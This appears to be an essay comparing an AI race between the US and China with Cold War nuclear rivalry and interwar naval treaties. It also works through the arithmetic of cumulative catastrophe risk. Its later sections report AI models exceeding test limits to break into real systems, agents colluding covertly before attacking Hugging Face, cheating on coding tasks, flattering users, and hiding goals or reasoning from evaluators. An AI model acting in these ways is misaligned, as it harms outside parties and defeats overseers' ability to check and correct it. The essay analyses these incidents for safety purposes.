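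A link between arms races and war doesn't prove that the races cause the wars. States that expect to fight each other have good reason to arm first, so hostility might produce both. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, criticised this whole line of research for not separating a direct effect from an indirect or spurious one. Gibler and colleagues tried to allow for hostility by modelling the start of a dispute and its escalation as separate processes, but hostility is hard to measure. Nioutsikos says the debate appears to have reached a stalemate, and proposes using statistics to find periods when both sides were arming, then studying each case to learn why they armed.

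Counts of how often arms races end in war are a weak guide to the United States and China. In later work, Sample found little sign of a link between arms races and war after 1945, when the major powers had nuclear weapons. The counts also rely on military budgets, but most of the money going into AI comes from companies, so two countries could race for years without it showing in the figures.

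## How well was the Cold War competition managed?

The United States and the Soviet Union avoided a major war with each other for more than forty years, but it took them two decades and a near-catastrophe to set up the arrangements now called Cold War management. The argument for balance is modeled mostly on the later years, when both sides had large arsenals, a direct line between their capitals and regular talks. Even then, the arsenals kept growing and warning systems still gave false alarms of attack.

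### Before and after 1962

When the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, the United States had about 200, according to Vaynman and Williams (2005), and by 1953 both countries had hydrogen bombs roughly a thousand times as powerful. They had few agreed ways of handling a crisis. They quarrelled repeatedly over Berlin and came close to war in October 1962 over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Some of President Kennedy's advisers wanted to invade the island, not knowing that it held Soviet nuclear warheads. The National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022) recounts that the warheads arrived on 4 October and left on 1 December, and that American intelligence did not detect them in that time.

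The Cuban missile crisis frightened both governments into improving their communications. Messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev had taken hours to arrive, so in 1963 the two countries set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow. They revised the hotline agreement in 1971 and again in 1976. The 1976 protocol may have stayed entirely secret until 2013, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). Regular talks on limiting long-range nuclear weapons began in 1969, twenty years after the first Soviet nuclear test, and produced their first agreements in 1972.

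Other rules were never written down. The historian John Lewis Gaddis listed several in his 1986 article *The Long Peace*. Each side respected the other's sphere of influence, avoided direct fighting, treated nuclear weapons as a last resort and didn't try to overthrow the other's leaders.

By the late 1960s both sides also had a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack. They got it by putting missiles in hardened underground silos and on submarines.

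### The arsenals and the bill

None of this stopped the build-up of nuclear warheads, nearly all of which were American or Soviet. The world totals in the table come from *Historical nuclear weapons stockpiles and nuclear tests by country*.

| Year | Nuclear warheads worldwide |
|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 |
| 1950 | 304 |
| 1955 | 2,636 |
| 1960 | 20,285 |
| 1965 | 37,741 |
| 1970 | 38,164 |
| 1975 | 47,454 |
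| 1980 | 54,409 |
| 1985 | 61,662 |
| 1990 | about 51,900 |

The total number of warheads grew fastest before 1962, but it still rose by almost two thirds between 1965 and 1985. The American stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967 and had fallen to 22,217 by late 1989, according to Pentagon figures in The Physics Factbook's *Number of Nuclear Warheads*. The Soviet stockpile grew until 1986, when it reached about 40,000, according to *Number of Nuclear Warheads by Country (1946-2019) (2026 Updated)* (2025). The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945-2013* (2013) estimates that the two superpowers built about 97 percent of the roughly 125,000 warheads produced since 1945.

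Brookings' *Estimated Minimum Incurred Costs of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Programs, 1940-1996* puts American spending on nuclear weapons through 1996 at $5,481 billion in 1996 dollars. That was about 29 percent of US military spending over the period, according to *Nuclear Reckoning* in Issues in Science and Technology. The average was $96 billion a year, or roughly $200 billion in today's money. American technology firms have committed about four times as much per year to AI, if Graylin's figure is right. The Soviet Union paid for a similar arsenal out of a much smaller economy.

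### Did the superpowers need to match each other?

The optimistic reading of the Cold War draws on the theory of the nuclear revolution, whose best-known advocates were the political scientists Robert Jervis and Kenneth Waltz. They argued that once both sides have a secure second strike, neither can win a nuclear war, so extra weapons bring no advantage. On this view, a state doesn't have to attack a rising rival before the rival grows too strong, and it can fall behind in one kind of weapon without much worry. Crises should also become rarer, because the side defending what it already has usually cares more and will run greater risks.

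If a state has 1,000 warheads and a fifth would survive a surprise attack, it could still destroy 200 cities or bases, whether the attacker started with 1,000 warheads or 3,000. But if better sensors and more accurate missiles cut the surviving share to 1 percent, only ten warheads would be left, and missile defences might stop some of those. The theory therefore depends much more on how many warheads survive than on how many each side has.

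The record supports much of this theory. The Soviet Union was far behind the United States in the early 1960s and had far more warheads by the 1980s, and neither gap led to an attack. Even the theory's recent critics accept that nuclear weapons helped prevent wars between great powers, as the political scientist Paul Avey shows in *Just Like Yesterday?* (2023), a review of four of their books.

The theory doesn't explain why the superpowers went on racing. Brendan Rittenhouse Green tried to explain it in *The Revolution that Failed* (2020), using some 20,000 pages of documents from American archives, mostly from 1969 to 1979. He argues that the nuclear balance was delicate because a new technology could make a safe weapon vulnerable, so states had to keep investing to preserve their ability to retaliate. A state could also gain by making its rival doubt its own ability to retaliate, even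 without destroying that ability. An anxious rival might start fewer crises or spend its money on weapons it was bad at making.

In Green's account, American leaders used arms control to compete. They wanted to limit the number of weapons, where the Soviets were strong, but not their quality, where the Americans were strong. In the 1970s the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, told his British counterpart that cruise missiles were attractive partly because they made verification harder. This counts against the hope that talks will calm an AI race, because the talks in Green's history were partly a way to shift the competition from quantity to quality.

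Lieber and Press reach a similar conclusion in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution*, and argue that better accuracy, sensors, data processing and AI are now weakening the stalemate. They also argue that a small arsenal can endanger its owner. It discourages attack in peacetime, but once a war has started it gives the enemy a reason to strike first, because destroying the arsenal would remove the threat.

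In *H-Diplo Roundtable XXIII-11*, Talmadge, Cunningham and colleagues (2021) mostly praised the evidence in Green's book but disagreed about what it proves. Charles Glaser, who helped develop the theory that Green attacks, replied that the theory never implied that states should ignore threats to their retaliatory forces. The United States kept missiles on land, at sea and on aircraft so that no single breakthrough could disarm it, and an attack on one group would have warned the others. Glaser conceded that Soviet submarines were more vulnerable than outsiders knew. But they were most exposed while Soviet land-based missiles were still fairly safe, so the Soviet Union could probably have retaliated throughout.

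Fiona Cunningham noticed that the American leaders in the documents Green cites never explained how a better arsenal would help them in a crisis if the Soviets could still destroy American cities. She also pointed to China, which for decades kept a small arsenal meant only for retaliation and didn't try to match the superpowers. She suggested that a book about China might be called *The Revolution that Succeeded*. That example is weaker now, because the Pentagon estimated in 2022 that China would have about 1,500 warheads by 2035. Perkovich (2021) complains in *Nuclear Revolution Theory Survives Attack* that Green attacks a straw-man version of the theory.

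Glaser seems to have the better case on whether either side could have won, and Green on how the governments behaved. Together, their arguments make the Cold War an uncomfortable precedent for the view that gradual AI progress leads to a stable balance, because it suggests that two rivals can be safe from conquest, have good reason to know it, and still spend trillions looking for an advantage.

Avey argues that leaders avoided war largely because they feared losing control of events. If they had trusted themselves to keep a war limited, they might have been more willing to start a small one. In 1958 President Eisenhower told his advisers that someone had described mutual deterrence as an umbrella under which small wars could be fought, though Eisenhower was sceptical. If Avey is right, the risk of accident, which was real, helped keep the peace.

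### Three near-accidents

On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban crisis, the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried one nuclear torpedo, surfaced near American warships to recharge its batteries. The National Security Archive (2022) reconstructed what happened next from Soviet submariners' recollections. American aircraft flew low overhead, shone searchlights and fired cannon past the boat. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had begun, ordered a dive and called for the crew to prepare the torpedo.

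A signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway, so Savitsky couldn't get below quickly. Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine's brigade, was still outside and saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking. He called Savitsky back and calmed him down, and the order never reached the torpedo officer. These recollections describe something more haphazard than the popular version, in which Arkhipov vetoed a launch that needed three officers' consent. They are imperfect evidence, because none of the people who described the order had witnessed the exchange, and Arkhipov himself avoided the subject in his only public account. The Americans knew nothing about the order at the time.

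The second case happened after the hotline, the tacit rules and the first treaties were in place. On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which watches for missile attacks, showed a massive Soviet launch because software that simulated an attack had somehow got into the live display. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a military assistant woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, and told him that 250 missiles were on their way, then said in a second call that there were 2,200. Brzezinski was about a minute from calling Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed nothing. By then, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, without Carter on board.

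The 1979 false alarm ended when satellites and radars failed to confirm an attack. Defence Secretary Harold Brown assured Carter that staff had identified the warning as false in less than six minutes and that no nuclear forces had gone on alert (see his memorandum in Odom, Brzezinski and Brown (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*). Documents that the National Security Archive released later suggest that NORAD had concluded, eight minutes after the warning, that an attack was under way. Brown, who had reasons to be reassuring, also wrote that new rules had ruled out a repeat. Seven months later a 46-cent chip failed and changed zeros in routine messages to twos, and American bomber crews started their engines in response to a false warning of 200 missiles.

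The two sides communicated poorly after the 1979 alarm. Five days later, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to Carter that the incident was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The Americans replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable", wording that a senior State Department adviser thought gratuitously insulting. The Soviets answered that they weren't satisfied.

On 26 September 1983, sunlight reflecting off clouds triggered a Soviet satellite warning that the United States had launched five missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, on duty in a bunker outside Moscow, had orders to pass the warning up the chain of command, as RFE/RL recounts. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, killing 269 people, and relations with the United States were terrible. Petrov judged the alarm false because he thought a real American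 attack would involve far more than five missiles and he didn't trust the new satellites, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*. Minutes later, ground radar detected no missiles.

Such an error was especially dangerous in the early 1980s because tensions were high. In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, made watching for a surprise nuclear attack its main objective, according to History News Network's *The Soviet Side of the 1983 War Scare*. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) reported that an American advisory board concluded in 1990 that the United States might have inadvertently put relations on a "hair trigger" in 1983.

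The race for better weapons made false alarms more dangerous. Accurate missiles threatened silos and command centres, so each side had a reason to launch before the enemy's missiles landed. In the late 1970s American planners added an option to launch while under attack, which the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair thought weakened earlier safeguards. The Soviets built Perimeter, a partly automatic system that could order retaliation if a strike killed their leaders. Leaders can wait if they are confident that their forces could retaliate after an attack, but neither side was confident enough to rely on waiting.

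### Ferguson's case for an early détente

The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, compares the present with this more dangerous period. He sees two barely controlled races, one among a handful of American companies, which he likens to the Mafia wars, and one between the United States and China, which he likens to the nuclear race of the late 1950s and early 1960s. He wants Washington and Beijing to move straight to détente, the relaxation of tension that the superpowers reached in the 1970s.

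Ferguson worries most that China has rational grounds for fear. Anthropic's Mythos gave the United States at least six months with a hacking tool that China didn't have, and an attacker needs to find only one flaw, while a defender has to fix them all. China might decide to act before it suffers a crippling cyberattack. He thinks the obvious move would be to assert control over Taiwan, perhaps simply by claiming the right to collect customs duties there, which would give China power over the island's chip factories. He believes this crisis is much closer than most experts assume, though he doesn't estimate how likely it is.

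He proposes that the two countries use their joint dominance of advanced AI to keep models as capable as Mythos from spreading, much as the nuclear powers have tried to do with nuclear weapons since the late 1960s. The companies would sign a binding agreement to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public.

Ferguson recognises that the Soviets refused to discuss arms limits until they had caught up. He thinks China should want talks now, because it is behind and therefore vulnerable. This is the weakest step in his argument, because other states in that position have refused limits. In 1946 the Soviet Union had no bomb, yet it rejected the American plan for international control and built one. Germany was also behind when it turned down Churchill's proposed naval holiday. A state that expects to catch up, as China may, has reason to delay talks.

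The leader may not want to stop either. Ferguson quotes Anthropic's advice to Washington in May to "lock in a 12-24 month lead". His historical parallel for the present also shifts between the late 1950s, when each side had nuclear weapons, and the years of American nuclear monopoly. That monopoly lasted four years, while Anthropic expected others to match Mythos within six to 18 months.

His case doesn't depend entirely on the parallel, though. The superpowers didn't install the equivalent of a telephone line until after the Cuban Missile Crisis, though they could have built it sooner with the technology they had.

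### Where the comparison breaks down

AI has no clear equivalent of a secure second strike. Two hundred surviving warheads can destroy a country no matter how many warheads that country has, so a state could fall behind in numbers and stay safe. It isn't obvious that any fixed level of AI would protect a state against a much stronger system, such as one that finds flaws in the state's networks faster than its engineers can repair them. The threats of sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed would be a weak substitute for a second strike.

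The United States and China still have nuclear weapons, which may be enough to prevent conquest, as Fearon argues. The AI rivalry would then take place under an existing stalemate, more like the later Cold War than the earlier one. Lieber and Press's warning matters here because, if AI helps to find submarines and mobile missiles, the race could undermine the stalemate that makes it tolerable. China's nuclear build-up would be a sensible precaution against that, but Washington would probably see it as a threat.

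Private companies also lead AI development, whereas governments ordered, owned and guarded nuclear weapons. A hotline works because the leaders at each end command the weapons. A president who promised restraint on AI would still have to impose it on the companies.

Civilian use makes the difference larger. Nuclear weapons came before nuclear power, and the first nuclear power station opened in 1951. Ferguson counts about 12,300 warheads and 436 operating reactors today. With AI, the civilian product came first and has more than a billion users, and the same model can be used to write software for a hospital or to attack one. Kreps and colleagues argue that traditional arms control is ill-suited to AGI for reasons like this, and suggest an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. The superpowers never had to make that separation in a central part of their own economies.

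Finally, the Cold War ended because one side collapsed. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, forty-two years after its first nuclear test, so nobody knows whether the balance would have lasted another forty years. Historians disagree about how much the arms race contributed to the collapse. Matching American weapons didn't save the Soviet state, whose economy had fallen far behind, and a Chinese leader who studies that history might conclude that parity with the United States isn't enough.

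## Does danger add up in a race that never ends?

Danger adds up in an endless race unless the yearly chance of catastrophe keeps falling quickly. In 2026 AI companies caught some serious faults while the damage was still small. But their models improved faster than outsiders could learn to test them, and outside reviewers judged the risk from one leading company's models to be low mainly because the models' abilities were limited.

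### What a small yearly risk becomes

A catastrophe here means something the world couldn't undo, such as a nuclear war or a permanent loss of control over AI. If the chance of one is *p* each year, regardless of what happened in earlier years, the chance of at least one in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A risk of 1 percent a year becomes 39 percent over 50 years and 63 percent over 100.

The total risk is much smaller if the yearly risk shrinks. Suppose the yearly risk starts at 1 percent and falls by a tenth each year, to 0.9 percent, then 0.81 percent, and so on. The chance that a catastrophe ever happens is then about 9.5 percent, and two thirds of that comes in the first decade.

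| Yearly risk | Chance within 10 years | Within 50 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| Starts at 1%, falls by a fiftieth each year | 9% | 27% | 35% |
| Starts at 1%, falls by a tenth each year | 6% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Starts at 0.1%, rises by a twentieth each year | 1% | 19% | 93% |

If the yearly risk of disaster starts at *p* and falls by a fraction *g* each year, the chance that disaster ever happens is about 1 − e^(−*p*/*g*). Halving today's risk therefore lowers that chance as much as making the risk fall twice as fast. This holds only if the risk keeps falling. If it settles at 0.1 percent a year, each further century brings an almost 10 percent chance of disaster.

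A short race to a finish line can be as dangerous as a long race without one if rushing raises the yearly risk. But the short race stops being dangerous when somebody wins, provided the winner's technology is safe.

Risk may also be better measured per model than per year. If each major new model carries a 0.1 percent risk, ten models a year carry a total risk of about 1 percent, and twenty carry about 2 percent. Faster progress would then raise the yearly risk even if no model were more dangerous than the last.

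Nobody knows the real value of *p* for AI, and a safe record is only modest evidence that it is low. Suppose the yearly risk is equally likely to be 2 percent or zero. After fifty years without a catastrophe, there is still a 27 percent chance that it is 2 percent. Rendall and colleagues complain that governments treat nuclear deterrence as if it will work for ever, although it is statistically almost certain to fail in the long run. Failure is almost certain only if the yearly risk does not shrink towards zero, and the Cold War's false alarms suggest it was well above zero then.

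### Why competition may keep the risk up

Miles Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks that fierce competition makes a crisis likely. His main evidence is that companies allow less time for outside testing. He accepts that better-organised safety work explains part of this reduction, but argues that if it explained all of it, companies would have fixed a larger share of known faults before release in 2025, and they didn't. For example, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, and there were reports that Anthropic's Claude Code was cheating on programming problems.

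The companies expect this pressure. Brundage notes that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said the company might relax its safeguards if others did. Such a clause protects a careful company from losing to a careless one, but it also lets lower standards spread between companies. If each of three companies has an independent 10 percent chance of lowering its standards in a given year, there is about a 27 percent chance that at least one does, and the others may then follow.

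Anthropic's critics say it has since loosened its policy. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a dispute between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, who scrutinises AI companies. Calvin objects that the latest version drops the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it can't give enough assurance about the risks. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. He argues that a company can raise safety standards across the industry, in what he calls a "race to the top", much more effectively if it is at the frontier. He also lists safety measures that have cost Anthropic business, including strict limits on what its models will do in biology. Those costs count in his favour, but his theory still gives a careful company a reason to keep pace with careless ones.

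Caution also sets a state back further as progress speeds up. An extra month of testing lets rivals get 6 percent ahead if capability doubles every year, and 26 percent ahead if it doubles every three months.

A careful company's work may still end up with a careless one if it is stolen. Brundage cites a RAND finding that the leading companies were years away from being able to stop sophisticated state hackers from stealing their models, while those companies expected to build extremely capable systems within months or years.

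Governments feel a similar pressure to drop precautions. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls the result the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which a state puts off safety rules until it has an unassailable lead. Abiri, a law professor in China, argues that this makes sense only under three assumptions, all of which he rejects: that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that rules slow companies enough to matter, and that being first brings more security than hasty deployment takes away.

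His evidence against a lasting lead is that, in a popular ranking based on users' votes, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. Epoch's estimates of the gap in months also show Chinese companies repeatedly catching up. His evidence that rules don't slow companies is weaker, because much of the research is about environmental regulation, which generally does little harm to competitiveness. Testing a model before release takes time as well as money, and companies in a race are short of time.

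If the race never ends, the policy has a simpler flaw, because a government that plans to win before dealing with the dangers will never get to them.

So far, the US and China have deregulated less than their talk of racing would suggest. In 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on AI regulation by US states, but it never became law. China's 2023 rules for AI services dropped a licensing requirement from the draft but kept security assessments and strict content controls.

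Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race to superintelligence: being overtaken by a rival, provoking a war, and losing control of the AI. The first adds up differently from the other two, because a country that falls behind in a race without a finish line may be able to catch up, while a single nuclear war or loss of control could do permanent damage.

Speed adds to the danger of war. Rendall and colleagues worry that states will let AI make nuclear launch decisions, especially weaker states that are losing ground. Brundage describes a "flash war", named after the stock market's flash crash of 2010, in which automated systems on both sides escalate before anyone can step in. People kept the Cold War's false alarms from escalating because they had at least a few minutes to doubt them.

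Rendall and colleagues argue that racing also makes a loss of control more likely. It leaves less time and money for alignment, which means getting AI to pursue the goals people intend. It makes cooperation on safety research harder for the United States and China, and it encourages secrecy, which hampers public debate about the risks. With many developers, the outcome may depend on the least cautious one. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects aiming at AGI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

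Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew the opposite conclusion from the same fears. In 2024 he argued that the United States should race hard because a healthy lead would let it use some of that time for safety work at the critical moment. Rendall and colleagues reply that the Trump administration has shown little interest in whether a superintelligence would be aligned.

A race without a finish line adds another problem because it may have many critical moments. If a leader seven months ahead delays each new model by a month, it uses up its lead after seven models, unless it can make up the time or its rival mostly copies the leader's models and so slows down too.

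### What went wrong in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 showed how AI agents can fail in the real world. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' computer systems during hacking tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given it access.

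Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately connected Claude Mythos 5 to the internet and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and did things that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In all these tests, the models lacked the hacking safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models, so the results don't show how often its customers would see such behaviour.

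OpenAI had a similar incident in July, when its agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*, report that the agents had secretly communicated and worked together beforehand.

Anthropic's explanation of its own incidents fits Brundage's complaint about known faults. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company blamed poor operational security and two flaws in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. It had described both flaws in documents published with earlier models, but they were still present when its models had become good enough at hacking to break into real systems.

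Outside testers struggled to keep up as well. In June METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit to the model's abilities. It judged, partly from past trends and information from Anthropic, that the model probably couldn't yet automate research projects lasting several weeks. In September METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1. It based its assessment mainly on what Anthropic told it, including the model's scores on 212 tests, and on what it already knew about earlier models.

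Anthropic's risk ratings have gone up. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk of its models' misalignment contributing to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 the company's rating was "low". These ratings are judgments that nobody can convert into a *p*, but they don't suggest a risk that shrinks by a tenth each year.

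Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought the risk was probably "low", as the company had said. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The three reviewers, who work at METR, relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication but removed nothing.

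Brundage had predicted this problem in 2025, when he wrote that the best argument for a system's safety was usually that it wasn't smart enough to do much harm, and that this argument wouldn't last much longer. In an endless race, capability keeps rising, so a company that relies on its models being weak has to find another safeguard before that one fails.

It may already be running out in AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic shared much more data, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

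Anthropic also disclosed lapses in its own work. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several, including a case in which unmonitored agents had unrestricted access to sensitive resources. The company had also graded models on their written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide what it is thinking. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing this, and a company that kept similar lapses secret would look safer than it was.

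### Learning from small failures

The same incidents can also be used to argue that the risk is falling. Nobody has reported a catastrophe from any of them, and they led to changes. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of the development of its forthcoming Astra model in August, after finding that the model had made great progress in hacking. Eleven days later, OpenAI said it would slow its development of models while it overhauled its research systems, as X-Risk Daily also reported. The British institute stopped giving models internet access as standard in hacking tests. Anthropic searched 481 million records of its models' work and found no other case as serious as the four it had disclosed.

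Gradual progress is supposed to help because, if each model is only a little stronger than the last, its faults should show up while they are still easy to fix. Wide use also reveals faults that testing misses. If a model does something harmful once in 10,000 tasks, a test of 43 runs has a 0.4 percent chance of catching it, but it would happen about a hundred times in a million uses.

Developers need to learn from an incident before they build the next model. One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January, with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, but the company didn't find it until August, after it had built Mythos 5. The slowdowns may also have been short, since people were using OpenAI's finished GPT-6 Astra by October.

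Small failures don't reveal every kind of fault, either. Rendall and colleagues note that a system with the wrong goals would have reason to hide them, which is easier if it can recognise tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that dangerous abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. A fault that appears only above a certain level of capability causes no small failures beforehand, even if capability rises smoothly.

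The best-known case for optimism is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They want governments to focus on resilience, the ability to absorb failures and recover from them. Hospitals, software companies and public health agencies would defend against misuse regardless of which AI model an attacker used. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting advanced AI to a few trusted organisations, because that would concentrate power and leave everyone exposed if one of them failed.

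Resilience can limit the total risk by stopping accidents from becoming catastrophes. Suppose a serious AI accident has a 20 percent chance of happening each year, and one in twenty such accidents gets out of hand. The yearly risk of catastrophe is then 1 percent. If better defences halve the share that gets out of hand every ten years, the total risk over all time is about 14 percent, even though accidents stay just as frequent. The total risk can therefore stay limited without perfect AI models, but only if defences keep improving faster than the accidents get worse.

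The incidents of 2026 count against the claim that slow adoption gives people time, because outsiders were harmed without any customer having to adopt anything. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were working inside OpenAI, and Anthropic's four cases happened during tests.

Companies also have commercial reasons to avoid failures. Uber sold its self-driving programme after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023. Waymo, which had a better safety record, kept expanding. OpenAI's withdrawal of a flattering version of GPT-4o suggests that AI companies respond to such pressure too.

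Market pressure works less well at preventing rare disasters whose victims mostly have no connection to the company. Suppose a precaution costs $5 billion and lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. If the company is worth $1 trillion and would lose everything, the precaution is worth only $1 billion to it, so it isn't worth buying. But if the world would lose $100 trillion, the same precaution is worth $100 billion to the world.

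Safety methods are improving, but from a low base. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR judged that regularly assessing a whole company was much more promising than testing a single model when it comes out. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, is more cautious. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made the models safer or only taught them to do well on the tests.

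### Dangers that don't need a rival

A single developer with no competitors would face many of the same dangers. Rendall and colleagues explain that developers train AI by rewarding behaviour that stands in for what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. Even when a system behaves well, its developers can't tell from the training why, so it may behave differently in a new situation. Power and resources help with almost any goal, so a system with slightly wrong goals might seek both. A monopoly's staff could also misconfigure a test.

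Competition probably made the faults of 2026 harder to fix. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. So they had presumably been going too fast, and competition is a likely reason.

Ending the race would therefore reduce the danger without removing it. Suppose 0.4 percentage points of a 1 percent yearly risk come from competition and 0.6 from the technology itself. Without a race, the risk over a century drops from 63 percent to 45 percent. A single developer could reduce it much further by going slowly, but nothing would force it to.

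A monopoly would have its own dangers. Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators at home. Outsiders would also have no rival models to compare with the monopolist's, and nobody else could show that a safer method worked.

Some of the competition may be avoidable. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, at least judging by its public behaviour, and argue that American talk of a race could push China into one.

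Rivals can also make each other safer while they compete. No country gains if another loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share its methods for keeping control. During the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation. AI companies have a similar interest, but Cotra writes that legal and social obstacles make it very hard for competitors to share details privately. They learn about each other's safety work mainly from publications, which she thinks usually leave out the practical details another company would need to copy the work.

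## What happened when states tried to limit weapons that kept improving?

States have agreed to limit weapons that kept improving, and some of the agreements lasted for decades. But most of them limited what the parties could count, and the parties went on competing in what the agreements left out. In 1922 the leading naval powers stopped building battleships and began competing in cruisers. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of their missile launchers just as the Americans were putting several warheads on each missile.

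### The Washington Naval Treaty

Naval competition continued after Britain's victory over Germany. By 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan all planned battleships larger than any afloat. That November the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by offering to give up 30 American capital ships, 15 of them unfinished, if Britain gave up 23 and Japan 25. These figures come from *Naval Treaties* (Arms Control Wonk, 2012) by Michael Krepon, an American arms control expert.

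In February 1922, five powers signed a treaty that capped each navy's total tonnage. The treaty text in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) lists the limits.

| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
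| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The treaty also limited the quality of ships. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns wider than 16 inches, although Britain already had a 41,200-ton ship. With a few exceptions, the parties stopped building capital ships for ten years. After that, they could replace ships that were 20 years old (Naval Gazing, a naval history blog, 2018). The United States, Britain and Japan also promised not to build new fortifications on most of their Pacific islands.

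Japan had wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage but settled for 60. American codebreakers were reading Japanese telegrams, so Hughes knew the Japanese delegates would give way. Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons*, quotes senior Japanese naval officials, who reasoned that the arms race would intensify if the talks failed and that Japan "cannot compete with the United States numerically". They preferred a fixed 60 percent to a ratio that would keep getting worse.

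Costlow, an analyst at the National Institute for Public Policy in the United States, argues that treaties like this one mostly confirm what governments have already decided. Since 1919 British planners had assumed there would be no great war for ten years. The US Congress wanted to balance the budget, and Japan's navy minister had privately concluded that his country couldn't afford its building programme. Costlow is probably right that money made the deal possible. But Britain had ordered four enormous battlecruisers weeks before the conference, and it cancelled them because of the treaty.

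The American offer was also unusual because it came from the country with the most capacity to build ships. Hughes could make it because Congress was unlikely to pay for them, so he was trading away a lead that the United States might never have gained.

### What the treaty saved and what it distorted

By Krepon's figures, the United States gave up 771,000 tons of capital ships, Britain 591,000 and Japan 415,000. Together, this equals about 50 ships of the largest permitted size, though many of the ships given up were old or had only been planned. President Herbert Hoover later estimated that naval arms control had saved the United States $1 billion, according to American Foreign Relations' *Arms Control and Disarmament*.

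The treaty did not limit the number of smaller warships, as long as each stayed within 10,000 tons and carried guns no wider than 8 inches. Most cruisers of the First World War had been much smaller, with 6-inch guns. The maximum quickly became the standard, because no navy wanted a cruiser that would lose to a rival's. Costlow quotes the naval historian Stephen Roskill, who concluded that the conference had "ensured a substantial increase" in the size and armament of cruisers. Japan built especially powerful ones to use in place of the battleships it couldn't have.

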